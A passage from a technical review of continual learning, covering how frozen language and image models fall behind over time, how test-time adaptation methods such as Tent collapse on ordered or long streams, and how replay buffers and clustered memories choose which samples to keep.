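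None of the methods helped much with future years. Even the models retrained from scratch scored about 17 points lower on later years than on the current one. Outdated training may explain only part of that gap, because these models also scored higher on earlier years than on the current year, although they had trained on both. Newer pairs may be harder, or the average for earlier years may be higher because it includes more results from later models, which had more data and compute.

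### Web text over eleven years

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, separated outdated training from test difficulty by comparing every model with a reference model on the same test. They used 114 monthly collections of web text, from May 2013 to July 2024. Let $E_{i,j}$ be the average loss in predicting the next piece of text, for a model trained up to month $i$ and tested on month $j$. The reference loss $E_j^*$ comes from a model trained from scratch on data up to July 2024. The difference is called regret:

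$$R_{i,j}=E_{i,j}-E_j^*.$$

If month $j$ is hard for every model, both losses rise and the difference stays about the same.

Li and colleagues retrained a language model with 3 billion weights from scratch seven times, roughly every two years, and kept it frozen in between. Regret on general web text averaged 0.037 for the current month and 0.163 for later months. This means that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was about 4% and 18% higher than the reference's. Regret grew much more on some subjects than on others.

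| Test material | Regret, current period | Regret, later periods |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions and answers | −0.028 | −0.022 |
| Documentation of NumPy, a programming library from 1995 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Wikipedia, facts that stayed the same | 0.030 | 0.061 |
| Wikipedia, facts that changed | 0.035 | 0.080 |
| Stack Overflow, a programming forum | 0.056 | 0.146 |
| Documentation of PyTorch, a programming library from 2016 | 0.057 | 0.196 |

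Documentation for a new programming library goes out of date quickly, while answers to mathematics questions hardly do. Regret also rose for Wikipedia facts that had not changed, so outdated facts cannot fully explain the increase. Changes in wording or in what the web crawl covered may also matter.

The alternative to repeated retraining was to continue training one model every month. The best general recipe used half new and half old text and lowered the peak learning rate (the size of the training steps) over the months. It used 440 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion, about 2.6 times as many.

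| Training | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, new text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Monthly, half old text, falling learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

On general web text, continued training with replay did as well as retraining when tested on old months and better when tested on current ones. Part of that advantage comes from updating monthly, since a retrained model could be up to two years old when tested. Training on new text alone gave the lowest regret on current and later months but caused forgetting on old ones. Replay improved results on mathematics and NumPy but worsened them on Stack Overflow and PyTorch, where old text is less relevant. Retraining still did better than continued training on NumPy and, by about a point, on a set of 22 standard language tasks.

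### Does a frozen model always get worse with time?

Later work confirms that distance in time matters, but also shows that a frozen model's scores can rise. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate small language model on each year of three web-text collections, then measured how much worse each one did on a given year than the model trained on that year. The gap grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test, and grew faster when the test year came after the training year than when it came before.

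They then tested two fixed versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on material from different years. Both were less accurate at predicting citations in newer scientific papers but more accurate at answering questions about newer news articles. The news articles date from 2007 to 2020, long before the models' release in 2026, so changes in accuracy over that period don't show the models going out of date. The questions about later articles may have been easier, or the training data may have covered recent news more fully.

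The wording of the test can also create or remove a decline. *Test of Time* (2025) tested several language models on scientific papers from before and after their training cutoffs. Accuracy mostly fell after the cutoffs on fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from the papers, but it did not fall on multi-step questions that another language model had written from the same papers. This is probably because models can recognise text they saw in training, and rewriting removes that advantage. If so, some of the apparent decline comes from unfamiliar test text rather than lost ability.

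In other cases, the right answer changes. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares recorded answers at a model's training cutoff with those at a later date, using 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. If someone new has taken office since the cutoff, a frozen model that correctly learned the previous officeholder's name now gives a wrong answer.

### Features that the encoder never learned

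If an encoder has learned to use only colour, no classifier on its features can tell apart two new classes that differ only in shape, however many labelled images it is trained on. If only the classifier is outdated, retraining it on recent labels restores the accuracy.

A frozen encoder usually represents a new distinction weakly rather than not at all, so a classifier needs many labels to find it. Masip and colleagues describe a delivery robot whose vision network was trained for North America and Europe and then has to work in sub-Saharan Africa, with unfamiliar objects, road layouts and lighting. The network's existing features may cover some of these differences but not others.

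There is less direct evidence on missing features than on dates. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) describes a constructed case in which a pretrained encoder prevents correct classification, which proves that the failure is possible but not that it is common. *Unlocking Prototype Potential* (2026) compared frozen encoders on sequences of new classes and found that one trained with ImageNet labels generalised much worse than encoders trained without labels on larger datasets. Training on broader data therefore seems to leave fewer features missing, although these encoders also differed in their training objectives.

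The COVID-19 captions in TiC-CLIP leave it unclear whether an older model's image features are inadequate. A model trained before the pandemic might represent surgical masks well but not connect them with a new word. Fitting a classifier to its image features would show whether the problem was in the features or in their connection to the word.

### Separating the causes

A frozen network's accuracy cannot change unless the test images, the possible answers or the classifier change. An experimenter can therefore find the cause of a decline by changing one of these at a time. In an invented example, a frozen network scores 90% on ten classes at the start of a stream and 62% on 40 classes at the end. The table starts from the final score and removes the difficulties one by one, using recent test images until the last row.

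| Encoder and test | Accuracy | Gain | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, classifier fitted to labels from when each class first appeared | 62% | | |
| Frozen encoder, classifier refitted to recent labels | 68% | 6 | Outdated classifier |
| Encoder trained on the whole stream, classifier refitted in the same way | 72% | 4 | Features the frozen encoder lacks |
| The same encoder, choosing among ten classes at a time | 88% | 16 | Larger number of classes |
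| Frozen encoder at the start of the stream | 90% | 2 | Harder images or classes |

The second row is a refitted probe, like those that Hess, Jha and colleagues used in their experiments on co-observation. A drop in the probe's accuracy does not by itself prove that features are missing, because accuracy also falls as the number of classes grows. To test for missing features, the frozen encoder needs to be compared with one that has trained on the new material, using the same classes, labels and test dates. The last row also assumes that the two encoders would have done equally well at the start.

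With a nearest-class-mean classifier, the ten-class score needs no further training. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini show how to calculate it from the ranking of the classes. If the right class ranks above $b$ of the 39 others, it ranks first in a fraction $\binom{b}{9}/\binom{39}{9}$ of the ten-class sets that contain it. When only one wrong class ranks above the right one, $b=38$, so the image counts as an error among 40 classes but would be classified correctly in 77% of those ten-class sets.

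When test dates change but the classes do not, the most useful comparison is between a frozen model and a current one on the same date, as Li, Thomas and their colleagues did. The frozen model's earlier score is a poor reference because the later test may be easier or harder.

### When is the frozen network the baseline to beat?

A frozen encoder is hardest to beat when its pretraining was broad, the new classes resemble its training data, and the stream is too short or repetitive for a network to learn good features from scratch. It also needs no training steps on the stream. On CLEAR, a linear layer on frozen features reached about 92% accuracy on the current period, while the best network trained from scratch reached 77.8%. The frozen encoder also had a larger architecture and 700,000 extra unlabelled photographs, so the result is stronger evidence for pretraining than for freezing.

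*LibContinual* (2025) found that after a single pass over the data, methods trained from scratch often scored close to random guessing, while methods built on a frozen pretrained network did far better. But the pretrained methods scored so similarly on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet that these benchmarks could hardly distinguish between them. Both contain everyday objects that a broadly trained encoder can probably already recognize, so they reveal little about how it would handle new ones.

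Specialised pretraining can have the same effect in a narrow field. *Foundation Models as Class-Incremental Learners for Dermatological Image Classification* (2025) combined a frozen network trained on skin images with a small classifier. On three skin-lesion datasets, this combination could surpass the reference methods meant as upper bounds. The classifier also worked well with general-purpose CLIP features.

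Training a pretrained encoder further can still give higher accuracy than freezing it. *CIFNet* (2025) found frozen networks competitive overall, but a pretrained network that kept adapting scored highest on CIFAR-100. On the video dataset CORe50, a frozen network had the highest average accuracy. These comparisons all used labels during the stream. Masip and colleagues describe continual self-supervised training as almost unexplored for large pretrained models, so there is little evidence yet on whether training on unlabelled data alone could outperform the best frozen models.

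## What happens when a pretrained network keeps adapting to the unlabelled stream?

A network that keeps training on the stream could avoid the decline of a frozen one, but it can also end up less accurate than if it had stayed frozen. The clearest evidence comes from test-time adaptation, in which a classifier trained with labels keeps adjusting to the unlabelled images it has to classify. Experiments usually use photographs with artificial fog, blur or noise, which make recognition harder without changing the correct labels.

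### Training on the network's own confidence

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the method on which many later ones build. For each image, the classifier gives every class $c$ a probability $p_c$. Tent lowers the entropy of these probabilities:

$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c.$$

With two classes, entropy is 0.69 when both are equally likely, 0.33 when one has a probability of 90%, and zero when the network is certain. Minimising it therefore makes the network more confident. Wang and colleagues chose this target because confident predictions on corrupted images are right more often than uncertain ones.

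Tent changes only the normalisation layers. Such a layer standardises each feature $x$, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$x'=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

A deployed network normally uses a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ saved from training. Tent recalculates both from each test batch and trains $\gamma$ and $\beta$, less than 1% of the network's weights, by gradient descent on the entropy.

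On CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test images, Tent raised accuracy from 59.2% to 85.7%, but recalculating the statistics without any training already gave 82.7%. Wang and colleagues also shuffled the test images. In one difficult case, where a network trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers, Tent lowered accuracy from 28.7% to 20.2%. (Wang and colleagues report error rates, as do the NOTE and PeTTA papers below, so the accuracies in this section are 100% minus those rates.)

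### How confident errors reinforce themselves

Entropy has a trivial minimum, in which the network gives every image the same label with complete confidence. A small example shows how training can reach it. Let $a=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds that an image shows a cat and not a dog. The gradient of the entropy is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial a}=-a\,p(1-p),$$

so each step raises $a$ if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative, whether or not the prediction is right.

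Suppose a batch holds five cats and five dogs, and noise makes two dogs look like cats. Seven images then have log-odds of 1 for cat, and three have −1. Suppose training can only shift all ten log-odds by the same amount $b$. The last column gives the average push on $b$, which is the negative of the entropy gradient.

| Shift $b$ | Images labelled cat | Average entropy | Push on $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
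| 0 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 7, with 3 undecided | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The cat majority pushes the shift upwards, and this push nearly doubles by the time the last three dogs are misclassified as cats. Accuracy falls from 80% to 50% while the loss improves throughout, so tracking the loss would not reveal the drop in accuracy.

If five images leaned towards each class, their pushes would cancel, but any small shift would still grow. If the two groups' log-odds were 3 and −3, a small shift would shrink instead. A network whose predictions are uncertain is therefore at greater risk of collapse than one whose predictions are mostly confident. This fits the finding in *ZeroSiam* (2025) that weaker starting networks are more likely to collapse.

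Image corruption can cause the initial bias. In *CAMA*, Kang and Guo (2026) studied networks that match images with text, such as CLIP. Corruption makes the features of different images more alike, so more images are closest to the same class. Kang and Guo proved that if every image in a batch ranks one class first, the average probability of that class is at least $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the average entropy of the predictions. Once training has lowered $L$ to 0.1, that average probability is at least 90%. Entropy minimisation led to collapse in nearly all seven networks they tested.

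### What happens when a batch contains only one class

Ordered data cause a separate problem, even without gradient steps. Suppose one feature is high for cats and low for lorries, and a positive normalised value makes the network more likely to predict "cat". The mean saved from training is 5 and the standard deviation is 3.16.

| Batch of four images | Feature values | Normalised with saved statistics | Normalised with the batch's own |
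|---|---|---|---|
| Two cats, two lorries | 9, 7, 3, 1 | 1.3, 0.6, −0.6, −1.3 | 1.3, 0.6, −0.6, −1.3 |
| The same images in fog | 6, 4, 0, −2 | 0.3, −0.3, −1.6, −2.2 | 1.3, 0.6, −0.6, −1.3 |
| Four cats | 9, 7, 9, 7 | 1.3, 0.6, 1.3, 0.6 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

In the second row, fog lowers every value by 3. With the saved statistics, the network then misclassifies one cat as a lorry, while using the batch's own statistics removes the effect of the fog completely. In the third row, all four images are cats. Using the batch's own statistics subtracts what they have in common, just as it subtracted the fog, and the network misclassifies two of them as lorries.

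In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by comparing shuffled streams with streams in which a few classes dominate at a time. For ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, they sorted the images by class. Each batch held 64 images.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, ordered | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.7% | 57.7% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
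| New batch statistics only | 78.4% | 26.6% | 24.0% | 3.1% |
| Tent | 81.2% | 23.6% | 24.0% | 3.1% |
| NOTE | 79.9% | 78.9% | 29.7% | 19.4% |

Re-estimating the normalization statistics alone accounts for nearly all of Tent's drop in performance on the ordered streams and most of its gain on the shuffled CIFAR-10-C stream. Entropy training lowers performance on ordered CIFAR-10-C by only three more points.

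Real sequences gave similar results. On driving scenes with simulated rain, kept in their recorded order, accuracy was 87.7% without adaptation and 60.4% with Tent. NOTE reached 89.1%, but its accuracy varied between runs by more than its lead over the unadapted network. Tent also reduced accuracy on two sets of recordings from body-worn sensors and smartphones, while NOTE improved it on both.

Larger batches helped most methods because they contained a wider mix of classes, but the network has to wait for more images before it can answer.

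### Collapse over millions of images

Adaptation can fail even when the stream isn't ordered by class. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which one kind of corruption gradually replaces another over 7.5 million images. The benchmark draws images from random classes and adjusts the strength of the corruptions so that a frozen network's accuracy stays the same throughout each run. If an adapting network's accuracy falls during a run, the cause must therefore be the adaptation, rather than a harder test of the kind that lowers frozen networks' scores.

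They compared several methods against a frozen ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. ETA is a version of Tent that trains only on confident predictions that differ from the average of recent predictions. EATA adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values. RDumb runs ETA but resets all weights to their original values every 1,000 steps.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
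| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New batch statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Recalculating the statistics alone beat the frozen network at every level, so the gradient training must be what ruined Tent and ETA. The second row of this table and the ordered streams in NOTE together show two different failures. A class-ordered stream distorts the batch statistics immediately, while repeated training on the network's own predictions degrades the network slowly, even when the classes are shuffled.

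A short test can miss the slow failure. On an older benchmark of 750,000 images, ETA reached 43.8% accuracy, against 18.0% for the frozen network, and showed no sign of collapse. Press and colleagues found that the weights kept growing during training, but their size exploded only after accuracy had collapsed, so weight size can't be used as an early warning.

### When the same conditions return

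A network that keeps adapting might benefit from seeing the same changes repeatedly, as a security camera does with each day's changes of light. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) tested this in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* by running the same sequence of corruptions 20 times, with classes in correlated order.

Hoang and colleagues first reproduced collapse in a simple simulation with two classes of numbers, centred on 0 and 2. The classifier estimated the centre and spread of each class from the numbers it assigned to that class. At each step, they changed 10% of the correct labels for the upper class to the lower one. These errors pulled the centre of the lower class upwards, so the classifier assigned it more numbers from the upper class, which pulled the centre up further. Eventually the lower class contained all the numbers, with its centre at 1 and its variance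 up from 1 to 2. Without the label changes, the classifier remained accurate.

The table shows the results on images. RoTTA and TRIBE are earlier methods that take their training labels from an EMA copy of the network, and TRIBE also uses the original network as a reference. PeTTA, the method Hoang and colleagues propose, holds the network closer to its original state when its features drift from those of the original training data.

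| Method | CIFAR-10-C, first visit | CIFAR-10-C, 20th visit | ImageNet-C, first visit | ImageNet-C, 20th visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5% | 56.5% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| RoTTA | 75.4% | 29.7% | 31.7% | 0.4% |
| TRIBE | 84.7% | 82.0% | 36.4% | 0.1% |
| RDumb | 68.9% | 67.6% | 27.8% | 26.9% |
| PeTTA | 75.7% | 77.0% | 34.7% | 39.8% |

On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA was better than no adaptation for the first six visits and worse from the seventh. By the end, it labelled almost every animal a deer and most vehicles aeroplanes. Classes with similar features were the most likely to merge, so the pattern of collapse is partly predictable.

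The comparison with RDumb is probably unfair. Hoang and colleagues describe resetting the network after every 1,000 images, whereas Press and colleagues reset it after every 64,000 (1,000 batches of 64). ETA needs about 12,500 images to reach its best accuracy on a new corruption, so a network reset every 1,000 images never adapts for long enough to reach it.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) later ran many of these methods in one codebase for *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. PeTTA scored 36.9%, 22.6% and 6.0% on the three CCC levels, above the frozen network each time, which confirms that it resists collapse. But ETA with a reset every 1,000 steps scored 49.5%, 39.4% and 9.8%, reversing the ranking that Hoang and colleagues reported on their own CCC test.

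### Resetting the weights

A reset removes all accumulated errors, needs no labels and works with any adaptation method. The interval matters little as long as it is not too short. In tests by Press and colleagues, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps and between 46.0% and 46.7% with intervals from 500 to 2,000 steps. Resetting doesn't guarantee an improvement, though. With one of the nine architectures they tried, RDumb scored 8.0% on the hard level, against 9.3% for the frozen network.

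A full reset also erases everything useful the network has learned while adapting. Lim and colleagues measured this on four severe corruptions that returned 20 times, starting from ROID, a method that continually blends the adapted weights with the original ones. With full resets on a fixed schedule, accuracy was 35.6% on the first visit and 35.8% on the last. With their own method, which resets only when collapse seems likely and may leave the earlier layers unchanged, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 43.0%.

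Resets on a fixed schedule can also come too early, when adaptation is still useful, or too late, when the network has already collapsed (*RDumb++*, 2026). Lim and colleagues instead trigger a reset when a batch's predictions are more concentrated on a few classes than the running average. On the hard level of CCC, this raised ETA's accuracy to 17.1%, compared with 9.8% with scheduled resets.

On an ordered stream, however, concentrated predictions may be correct, because the camera may be showing only one kind of object. Lim and colleagues argue that the running average adjusts to this and that unnecessary resets do little harm. They report good results with strongly unbalanced classes, but their main ordered stream was a mild test, since ETA scored 43.6% with or without the ordering.

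Resets are also less reliable when images arrive one at a time. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026) reports that RDumb's predictions are then highly uncertain much of the time, and that it occasionally collapses.

### Balancing the batches with a small memory

NOTE deals with class order in two ways. Its normalisation layers use the saved training statistics unless an image's own statistics differ strongly from them, in which case the layers correct for part of the difference. It also trains on a memory of 64 images, chosen to cover the stream evenly in time and across predicted classes.

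On ordered CIFAR-10-C, the new layers alone gave 75.4%, the memory alone 72.5%, and both together 78.9%. A memory that sampled evenly over time and ignored the predicted classes did just as well on this dataset (79.5%) and about one point worse on the 100-class version, so most of the memory's benefit came from mixing images from different times.

The memory has to store images, which privacy rules may forbid, and the new layers have to be in the network before pretraining. Without labels, the memory also has to balance the classes using the network's predictions, which become misleading as the network collapses. RoTTA also uses a class-balanced memory, and it still collapsed over 20 visits. A balanced memory can correct for the order of the data, but it doesn't stop the network from training on its own wrong predictions.

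*The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) combines several remedies for streams that deliver one image at a time. The method stores one image per predicted class, trains towards fixed targets derived from the original network, and resets if reclassifying the stored images shows a collapse. It had the highest average accuracy in all 16 combinations of network, test protocol and stream order.

### Changing fewer weights

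Tent trains less than 1% of the weights and still collapses, so limiting the number of trainable weights does not prevent collapse alone. Changing a few scales and shifts is enough to push every image towards the same class.

Avoiding batch statistics is not enough either. Vision transformers normalise each image separately, so the class order cannot distort their statistics. But with a transformer on the medium level of CCC, EATA scored 38.5%, below the frozen network's 42.0%.

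Correcting only the network's outputs is safer than changing its weights. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, LAME, which works this way, reached 63.8% accuracy on ordered CIFAR-10-C, six points above no adaptation. On the shuffled version, it was slightly worse than no adaptation. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) similarly found that, on recordings of brain activity, methods that trained by gradient descent often did worse than no adaptation, while methods without such training were more stable. These more stable methods cannot learn new features, however, so they cannot help if the encoder doesn't represent the distinctions that matter.

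### Anchoring to the original network

The most direct way to keep a network close to its original state is to penalise changes to its weights. EATA does this, and it worked well with ResNet-50 but failed with the transformer, even with a stronger penalty. When Hoang and colleagues tested their method's components separately on ImageNet-C, average accuracy over 20 visits was 6.6% without any anchor and about 7% with a fixed penalty on the weights. It rose to 31.9% when they instead trained the network to keep its output probabilities close to those of the original network, and to 39.5% with the full method. This suggests that adaptation needs to preserve the network's behaviour, which a small change in the wrong weights can ruin.

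Many methods use an exponential moving average (EMA) of the network's weights, often called the teacher, as the reference. After $n$ steps, the original weights make up a share $\beta^n$ of the teacher, where $\beta$ is the fraction kept at each step. With the usual value of 0.999, that share falls to 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. The teacher gradually picks up errors from the network it is supposed to correct, then feeds them back into that network's training.

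*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) compared a teacher whose weights are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the student's with one whose weights never change. With a contrastive loss, both reached about 35% accuracy on a single pass through ImageNet-C. Over 20 passes, accuracy averaged 22.1% with the EMA teacher and 36.9% with the fixed one. On CCC, it was 5.8% with the EMA teacher, 31.8% with the fixed one and 16.8% without adaptation.

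A network adapts more slowly with a fixed teacher. In another test, an EMA teacher with $\beta=0.9999$ did better than a fixed one over 20 passes but much worse over 100. The best setting therefore depends on how long the network will run, which its operators may not know in advance.

### Pretrained encoders without a classifier

The contrastive experiment by Sójka and colleagues is the closest of these to the label-free learning in earlier sections, because its loss trains the encoder but not the classifier. Accuracy still collapsed with an EMA teacher, so methods that don't train on the network's own confidence can also fail in the long run.

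Taylor and colleagues provide some evidence on encoders that learn without labels from the beginning. They tested SCALE, the contrastive method of Yu and colleagues, on the same 40-class ImageNet stream they used for PCMC, and gave it the same offline start as PCMC. They ran SCALE with three encoder sizes and compared it with PCMC and a simpler baseline that stores whole images and periodically retrains on them. The table gives accuracy averaged over all the tests during the stream.

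| Encoder | Weights | SCALE | PCMC | Whole-image baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 30.4% | 56.6% | 51.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | 16.3% | 57.9% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 22.9% | 58.6% | 55.3% |

SCALE did worse with both larger encoders than with the smallest, while the other two methods improved with size. Taylor and colleagues think this is probably because SCALE has a limited number of training iterations, which makes a larger network harder to train and lets its accuracy fall as the stream goes on. The other two methods' results fit this explanation, since they train for 300 epochs in each sleep phase. But those methods also differ from SCALE in other ways, and SCALE's accuracy did not fall steadily with size, since it was higher with ResNet-50 than with the smaller ResNet-34.

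Too few updates also cannot fully explain a loss of ability. A pretrained encoder that receives hardly any training should change little, so either the updates it did receive were harmful or pretraining had worked less well for the larger networks. SCALE was not designed for pretraining, and Taylor and colleagues used settings close to those for another dataset, though they tried others without substantial improvement. Their comparison of network sizes doesn't include frozen copies of the pretrained SCALE encoders. Testing frozen copies on the same classes would show whether learning from the stream had made the encoders worse, and running SCALE with more training steps per batch would directly test whether too few updates were the cause.

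## Does replaying stored samples help, and which samples should be kept?

A replay buffer stores a limited number of past samples, which the learner uses to fill part of each training batch. Replay can help a network trained on a stream by rehearsing old material, breaking up batches of near-identical images, and supplying data for extra training steps when each new sample arrives only once. The best samples to keep for one of these purposes may work poorly for another.

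### When rehearsal helps

Du extended the gradient argument about forgetting to replay. If a share $\lambda$ of each batch consists of old data, a small training step no longer raises the old loss once

$$(1-\lambda)\,\langle g_{\text{old}},g_{\text{new}}\rangle+\lambda\,\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2\ge 0.$$

In the earlier example with $g_{\text{old}}=(2,1)$ and $g_{\text{new}}=(-1,1)$, the left side is $-(1-\lambda)+5\lambda$, which reaches zero at $\lambda=1/6$, so it would be enough to stop forgetting if one in six training samples were old. A real buffer gives only an estimate of the old gradient, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ stored samples.

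Du tested replay with about a thousand stored samples, using equal numbers of old and new samples in each batch. On the stream of digit pairs, replay cut average forgetting from 35.2 to 11.7 points. In a second test, where a network learned to predict flight delays for one group of airlines after another, replay cut forgetting from 10.0 to 3.8 points. When the flights arrived in date order, there was no forgetting, and replay made almost no difference.

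However, replay lowered accuracy on each of the last three digit pairs by four to six points, measured just after training on that pair. These classifiers were trained with labels, so the effects may differ in size in unsupervised learning.

### Reservoir sampling and first-in-first-out

Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform random sample of a stream whose length isn't known in advance. The learner stores the first $M$ samples. From then on, it stores the $n$-th sample with probability $M/n$, overwriting a randomly chosen stored one.

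Every sample seen so far then has the same chance, $M/n$, of being in the buffer. To see why, suppose this holds after $n-1$ samples, so each is in the buffer with probability $M/(n-1)$. The new sample overwrites any particular slot with probability $\frac{M}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{M}=\frac1n$. An earlier sample is therefore still there afterwards with probability

$$\frac{M}{n-1}\left(1-\frac1n\right)=\frac{M}{n}.$$

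A first-in-first-out (FIFO) buffer simply overwrites the oldest sample, so it always holds the latest $M$.

FIFO and reservoir sampling differ in how often the network trains on the same image. In the Split ImageNet-100 experiments of Lefebvre and colleagues, the buffer holds 2,500 images from a stream of roughly 114,000. The network takes three training steps for each batch of ten new images, and each step also uses 128 stored images. With FIFO, every image enters the buffer, and the network replays it about 38 times before it is removed. With reservoir sampling, only about $M(1+\ln(n/M))\approx 12{,}000$ images ever enter the buffer, so the network replays each of them about 360 times on average. Reservoir sampling covers the whole past, but with far fewer images and a greater risk of overfitting to them.

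### Choosing samples that differ

Reservoir sampling also copies any imbalance in the stream. If a robot spends 90% of its time in one room, about 90% of the buffer will show that room. The minimum redundancy rule (MinRed) of Purushwalkam and colleagues instead removes near-duplicates. The learner keeps a moving average of each stored image's features. When the buffer is full, the learner discards one of the two stored images with the most similar features and adds the new image.

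SCALE uses a different rule, which Yu and colleagues call uniform subset selection. After each batch, the learner pools the new images with the $M$ stored ones and computes features for all of them. It then repeatedly splits the group whose members differ most until there are $M$ groups, and keeps one image from each. The selection therefore depends on how all the images are spread, rather than only on the closest pair, as in MinRed.

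Suppose a buffer has three slots, and the stream delivers six frames of a kitchen, two of a hall and one of a garden.

| Rule | Contents at the end |
|---|---|
| FIFO | two hall, one garden |
| Reservoir sampling | on average 2 kitchen, 0.67 hall, 0.33 garden |
| MinRed or uniform subset selection | one of each, if frames of the same place have the most similar features |

The feature-based rules may keep a blurred frame in the buffer indefinitely because it resembles nothing else. They also rely on an encoder that is still learning. *CARES* selects images with a fixed encoder instead, but it needs class labels to divide up the memory.

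On KrishnaCAM, accuracy depended heavily on which frames the buffer kept. A MinRed buffer of 64,000 frames gave 17.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 1.7% for FIFO and 19.2% for shuffled frames. Even with 16,000 frames, MinRed reached 15.2%. On the Kinetics stream with 16 frames per clip, the latest 64,000 frames were already varied, and MinRed led FIFO by only 0.3 points.

### PCMC: clusters of image patches

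PCMC, the method of Taylor and colleagues, groups stored material into clusters. It cuts each image into patches, because parts recur across classes. Fire engines and ambulances both have tyres, for example, and tyres vary less in appearance than whole vehicles do. While the stream runs, the learner processes each patch as follows:

1. The encoder computes the patch's features $z$, and the learner finds the nearest cluster centre $c$.
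2. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the patch starts a new cluster in short-term memory. The threshold is a high percentile of recent distances, so it adjusts as the features change.
3. Otherwise, the patch joins the nearest cluster, whose centre moves slightly towards it: $c\leftarrow(1-\alpha)c+\alpha z$.
4. Once a short-term cluster has gathered enough patches, the learner copies it to long-term memory and keeps it permanently. Short-term memory has a fixed size, and new clusters replace the ones that have gone longest without a match.

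In a sleep phase, the learner retrains the encoder on all the stored patches. The old centres no longer fit the new features, so it recomputes each centre from the first patch in the cluster. It then thins out the long-term clusters. A cluster of $m$ patches loses one with probability

$$\left(\frac{m-m_{\min}}{m_{\max}-m_{\min}}\right)^k.$$

With limits of 5 and 10 patches and $k=2$, a cluster of ten patches always loses one, a cluster of eight loses one 36% of the time, and a cluster of five never loses any.

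The table shows results on the 40-class ImageNet stream. Accuracy is the average over all tests during the stream, and memory is measured in equivalent whole images.

| Limit per cluster | Memory, with thinning | Accuracy | Memory, without thinning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 patches | 4,647 | 54.7% | 6,966 | 56.3% |
| 20 patches | 8,819 | 59.7% | 12,715 | 60.0% |
| 30 patches | 13,250 | 59.9% | 18,287 | 60.0% |

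Thinning saved about 30% of the memory with little loss in performance, except at the smallest size. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 patches added five points, but raising it further to 30 added almost nothing.

PCMC's offline training and unlimited memory make its setting much easier than a true single pass. It starts with 500 epochs on the first ten classes, and each sleep phase adds 300 (Lefebvre and colleagues report 200), so one sleep in each of the 15 later tasks would add 4,500 epochs on stored patches. This offline training matters a lot, since removing the sleep phases hurt PCMC more than any change in their timing.

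### CLIMB: clusters with a fixed limit

Lefebvre and colleagues designed CLIMB to keep the clusters but remove the pretraining, the sleep phases and the unlimited memory. It stores whole images, at most 2,500 in total. There are up to 100 short-term and 60 long-term clusters, with no more than 30 images in each. The rules are:

- If an image is further from every centre than 95% of the last 1,000 images were from their nearest centres, it starts a new short-term cluster.
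- Otherwise, it goes to the nearest cluster. In a short-term cluster, the learner adds the image and shifts the centre. In a long-term cluster, the image replaces a random stored one half of the time and is otherwise not stored.
- A short-term cluster that reaches 30 images moves to long-term memory.
- If this makes more than 60 long-term clusters, the learner merges the two most similar ones and keeps 30 of their images at random.
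- If the total exceeds 2,500 images, the learner deletes every short-term image except the first in each cluster.

Each training step combines ten new images with 128 stored ones, 64 from each memory. The centres of the replayed clusters then move to match the updated encoder. Lefebvre and colleagues expect images from the same cluster to be hard for the network to tell apart, which makes them informative negatives, while the clusters together cover the stream.

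In one run examined in detail, only 74 clusters reached long-term memory. Most got there early, because short-term clusters rarely grew to 30 images once the deletions began. Long-term memory was full by about the ninth of 20 tasks. After that, new material could enter only by replacing single images or by merging clusters.

### How much does the memory contribute?

Lefebvre and colleagues added CLIMB's parts one at a time on Split ImageNet-100 with 20 tasks, then replaced its memory with other buffers. The alignment loss, a form of distillation, keeps the features of replayed images close to those from a reference network. All versions had the same backward-pass budget, which is the number of images that training computes gradients through.

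| Training | Average over the stream | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR without memory | 19.6% | 22.6% |
| Clustered memory | 46.1% | 50.8% |
| Clustered memory and alignment to the network one step earlier | 46.6% | 51.5% |
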